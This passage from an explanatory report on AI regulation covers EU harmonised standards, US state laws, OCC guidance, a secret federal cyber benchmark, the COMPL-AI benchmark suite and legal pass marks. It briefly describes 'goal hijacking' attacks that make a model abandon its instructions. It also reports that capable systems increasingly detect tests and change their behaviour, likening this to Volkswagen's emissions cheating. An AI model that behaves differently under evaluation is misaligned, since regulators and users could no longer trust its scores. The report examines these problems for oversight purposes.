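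The first result is EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced on 19 October that the Official Journal had listed it.

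EN 18286 resembles ISO/IEC 42001 but has a different purpose. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company largely sets its own objectives. According to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, "quality" in EN 18286 means compliance with the whole Act. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has probably done some of the work, but the certificate does not give it the legal presumption. Estonia's standards body, EVS, links the new standard mainly to Article 17, which sets out the duties of high-risk providers, and notes that other standards will cover subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

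The first harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal therefore concerns how a company is run. No standard on measuring accuracy or robustness appears to have been listed there by early December.

Legislators have meanwhile postponed the requirements, partly so that standards and guidelines would be ready first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July, nine days before the requirements were due to apply. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

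The Commission had wanted to tie the law's start date to the availability of standards. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that legislators replaced this link with fixed dates that apply whether or not the standards are ready. This gives companies certainty about when they must comply but not about how. It also removes an incentive for companies to work slowly on the standards, since they supply many of the experts who write them and could have delayed the law that way.

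The European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has raised a related concern about who writes the standards. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission for more openness from the organisations that develop them, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The public has a stronger claim to know who shaped a harmonised standard than who shaped a voluntary one written mostly by companies, because a harmonised standard helps determine what the law requires in practice.

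### State laws in the United States

American states have tried a different way of rewarding companies that follow a standard, by giving them a defence in court. Colorado's original AI Act, signed in May 2024, aimed to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. A company accused of breaking it could defend itself by showing both that it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it was following a recognised risk framework, such as the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001.

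The first condition gave companies a reason to look for problems. The second would have been hard for a court to apply, because almost any organisation that documents its decisions can claim to follow the AI RMF. Organisations can at least be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, but a certificate would not show whether a lender's program discriminated.

Colorado postponed the law and then, as Dhiman notes, repealed and replaced it in 2026, apparently before any company had used the defence in court. Companies that adopted the AI RMF partly for legal protection in Colorado may still benefit from better risk management, but they can no longer rely on that defence.

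Texas has a narrower version. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or using AI with certain intents, including to discriminate unlawfully or encourage self-harm. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including testing (such as red-teaming) and internal review. An internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

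The Texas law refers to the most recent version of the profile, so if NIST revises the profile, the conditions for the defence change without a vote in the Texas legislature. That keeps the law current, but it gives legal weight to a document that NIST wrote as voluntary advice. Many companies may never need the defence, because the Texas discrimination rule requires intent, which is difficult to prove. A screening program that unintentionally rejects far more women than men would probably not violate the rule, whether or not its maker followed the profile.

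### What bank examiners look for

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued its framework for bank examiners on 4 November 2026. It groups testing with documentation, suppliers and internal audit under "assurance", the last of six pillars. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), how broad, rigorous, frequent and independent the tests should be may depend on how much is at stake.

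The OCC bases risk on consequences and autonomy more than on technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts. Monitoring may cover rare events as well as average performance, because a payments agent that handles 99.99% of transfers correctly could still cause a serious loss if it mishandles a large one. For more consequential uses, a bank may also test whether it can detect a failure, suspend the system and recover.

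The document uses the word "may" throughout. Morrison Foerster notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards or new expectations. The OCC's general policy, as reproduced on the regulations site CustomsMobile, is to limit numerical thresholds in its guidance and make clear that any it uses are only examples. A bank therefore cannot prove its tests are sufficient by pointing to a score. But the OCC's examiners visit banks, read internal records and ask follow-up questions, which gives them far more influence over banks' testing than NIST has over users of the AI RMF.

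### A federal benchmark that outsiders cannot see

Another American scheme does have a threshold, but it is secret. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

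This threshold triggers review and is not a pass mark. A high score brings a model into the scheme, but the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework but did not disclose the document or the testing metrics, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration still declined to produce key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

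There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a published set of hacking tasks could end up in training data and might show attackers what the government worries about. These risks do not explain why the definitions are secret too. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", although both terms reportedly determine which models the framework covers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be outside it.

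Smaller developers told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer models that appeared to have government approval. A voluntary review would then have some of the effects of certification without its main benefit, because customers would not know what the government had tested or how well the model did.

### COMPL-AI

COMPL-AI is the most thorough public attempt to connect a law to benchmarks. Philipp Guldimann and colleagues at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released it in October 2024. They derived 18 technical requirements from six principles behind the AI Act and matched those requirements to 27 benchmarks. For example, they interpreted robustness partly as giving consistent answers to reworded questions, and cybersecurity partly as resisting "goal hijacking", in which a user's text makes a model abandon its instructions.

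The researchers tested 12 language models and scored each from 0 to 1. Claude 3 Opus had the highest average, 0.89, and the tested models from Alibaba, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all averaged at least 0.75. Some of their individual scores were much lower. On discriminatory output, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.46 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B Chat scored 0.37. On goal hijacking, Llama 2 13B Chat scored 0.42. These models would have met a legal requirement for an average of 0.75 despite serious weaknesses in areas that the Act is meant to protect.

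A developer could also raise its "compliance" score just by training a more capable model, because the suite included MMLU and HumanEval, which test capability, and TruthfulQA and BBQ, whose scores tend to rise with capability. Some requirements had no adequate test. The researchers could not reliably assess explainability, for instance, and considered existing privacy benchmarks inadequate.

COMPL-AI also tests models, but the Act's accuracy requirement applies to a high-risk system in its intended use. A model's good score would therefore not show that a credit-scoring system built on it complies.

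The project showed that much of the Act's language can be turned into something measurable, and the attempt exposed the gaps. A Commission spokesperson welcomed it as a first step, but the scores have no legal status. In February 2025 LatticeFlow used the suite on two small models that DeepSeek had made by retraining models from Meta and Alibaba. The retrained models resisted goal hijacking less well than the originals. This kind of comparison is probably the best use of such a suite, because it can show a company that a modification has made a model worse even if nobody knows what score the law would require. The team later rebuilt the software on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing tool, which makes it easier for others to run and extend.

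### Could a benchmark score be a legal test?

Some laws depend on a number. In most American states, driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more is an offence, however well the person drives. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, but drivers know it in advance, the police can measure it in minutes, and a court doesn't need to decide what "too drunk" means. The AI Act similarly presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so needs extra safeguards, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

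Supporters of thresholds can point out that without them, an authority has to argue case by case about what is "appropriate". With a fixed limit, a small agency could enforce the law against a large company, and a family could tell from a published result whether a chatbot should be in use.

The first difficulty is that test results depend partly on chance. Suppose a law says that a benefits chatbot may wrongly turn away at most 2% of eligible households, and a laboratory tests each product on 1,000 of them. Legislators could allow up to 20 errors, which is 2% of the sample, or they could require strong evidence that the true rate is below 2%, which at the usual 95% confidence means no more than 12 errors.

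| True rate of wrong refusals | Chance of passing with up to 20 errors | Chance of passing with up to 12 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99% | 79% |
| 1.5% | 92% | 27% |
| 2% | 56% | 4% |
| 2.5% | 18% | under 1% |

The lenient rule passes some products that break the law, and the strict rule fails most products with a true rate of 1.5%, even though that rate is legal. A larger test reduces both kinds of mistake, but legislators still have to decide whether suppliers or families should bear the remaining risk. They also have to limit retries, because under the lenient rule a supplier whose product has a true rate of 2.5% would have a better than 60% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests.

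**Gaming.** Goodhart's law applies with more force when a score decides whether a company may sell its product. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had deliberately installed software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. Language models may behave this way without anyone designing them to. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) warns that capable systems increasingly detect tests and adjust their behaviour.

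An authority can make a test harder to game by keeping the questions secret and replacing them often. But a company that fails will want to see the questions it got wrong, and a court may agree that it should. The authority would then have to replace the questions it disclosed. A neutral expert could instead inspect the questions for the court under a duty of confidentiality, although the company would have to trust the expert.

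A pass mark written into law can quickly become outdated. GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. A 60% pass mark set in 2021 would have been demanding at the time but meaningless two years later. A legislature could avoid this by setting the goal in law and letting an agency choose the test, as the EU does with harmonised standards. But as the European delays show, an agency or committee may take longer to agree on a test than developers take to make it obsolete. The problem is smaller for limits on harm in a particular use. A 2% limit on wrong refusals remains meaningful as models improve, though the authority may want to tighten it.

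The most serious objection to using a threshold as a complete defence is that a pass can discourage people from looking further. If the chatbot passes the test for wrong refusals but gives dangerous advice to people in debt, a supplier with full legal protection would have little reason to investigate.

### Independent certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think independent certification could solve a problem for honest companies. Buyers cannot tell a careful supplier from one that only claims to be careful, so they discount both, and the careful one cannot recover the cost of its work. Economists call this a "market for lemons". Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital investors, in which 73% agreed that companies with better responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as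 good. Publishing more information voluntarily may not help, because a company that documents its weaknesses gives material to competitors and to lawyers who might sue it.

The paper argues that certificates should rest on outcomes in actual use, including evidence of benefit, rather than on benchmark scores or internal procedures. This answers part of the case against thresholds. But measuring those outcomes would be slow and expensive, as the biology trial with 153 beginners showed, and a supplier that updates its model every few months might never have a current certificate. The paper comes from the Digital Trust Council and advocates certification, so it is better evidence of the problem than of how well certification would work.

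Certification has failed before. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE mark after TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved its quality system. For years PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from the auditors, who had mostly examined paperwork and procedures rather than the product. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test devices, although it had to act on signs that something was wrong. An AI supplier could likewise pass an audit of its management system while selling a chatbot it knows is faulty.

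Certifiers have a reason to be lenient, because the company being inspected usually pays for the inspection and can choose a more agreeable firm next time. A regulator could instead assign the certifier, collect the fee itself and require surprise tests of the version that customers use. Surprise tests are easier to run on a chatbot than on implants, because a tester with an ordinary customer account can query the chatbot at any time without telling the supplier.

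With these safeguards, a legal threshold would make sense for a narrow and serious error with a known right answer, such as wrongly refusing a benefit. It would be safer as a minimum requirement than as protection against legal challenges. An authority could ban a chatbot that failed the test, but a family harmed by a chatbot that passed could still complain, appeal or sue.
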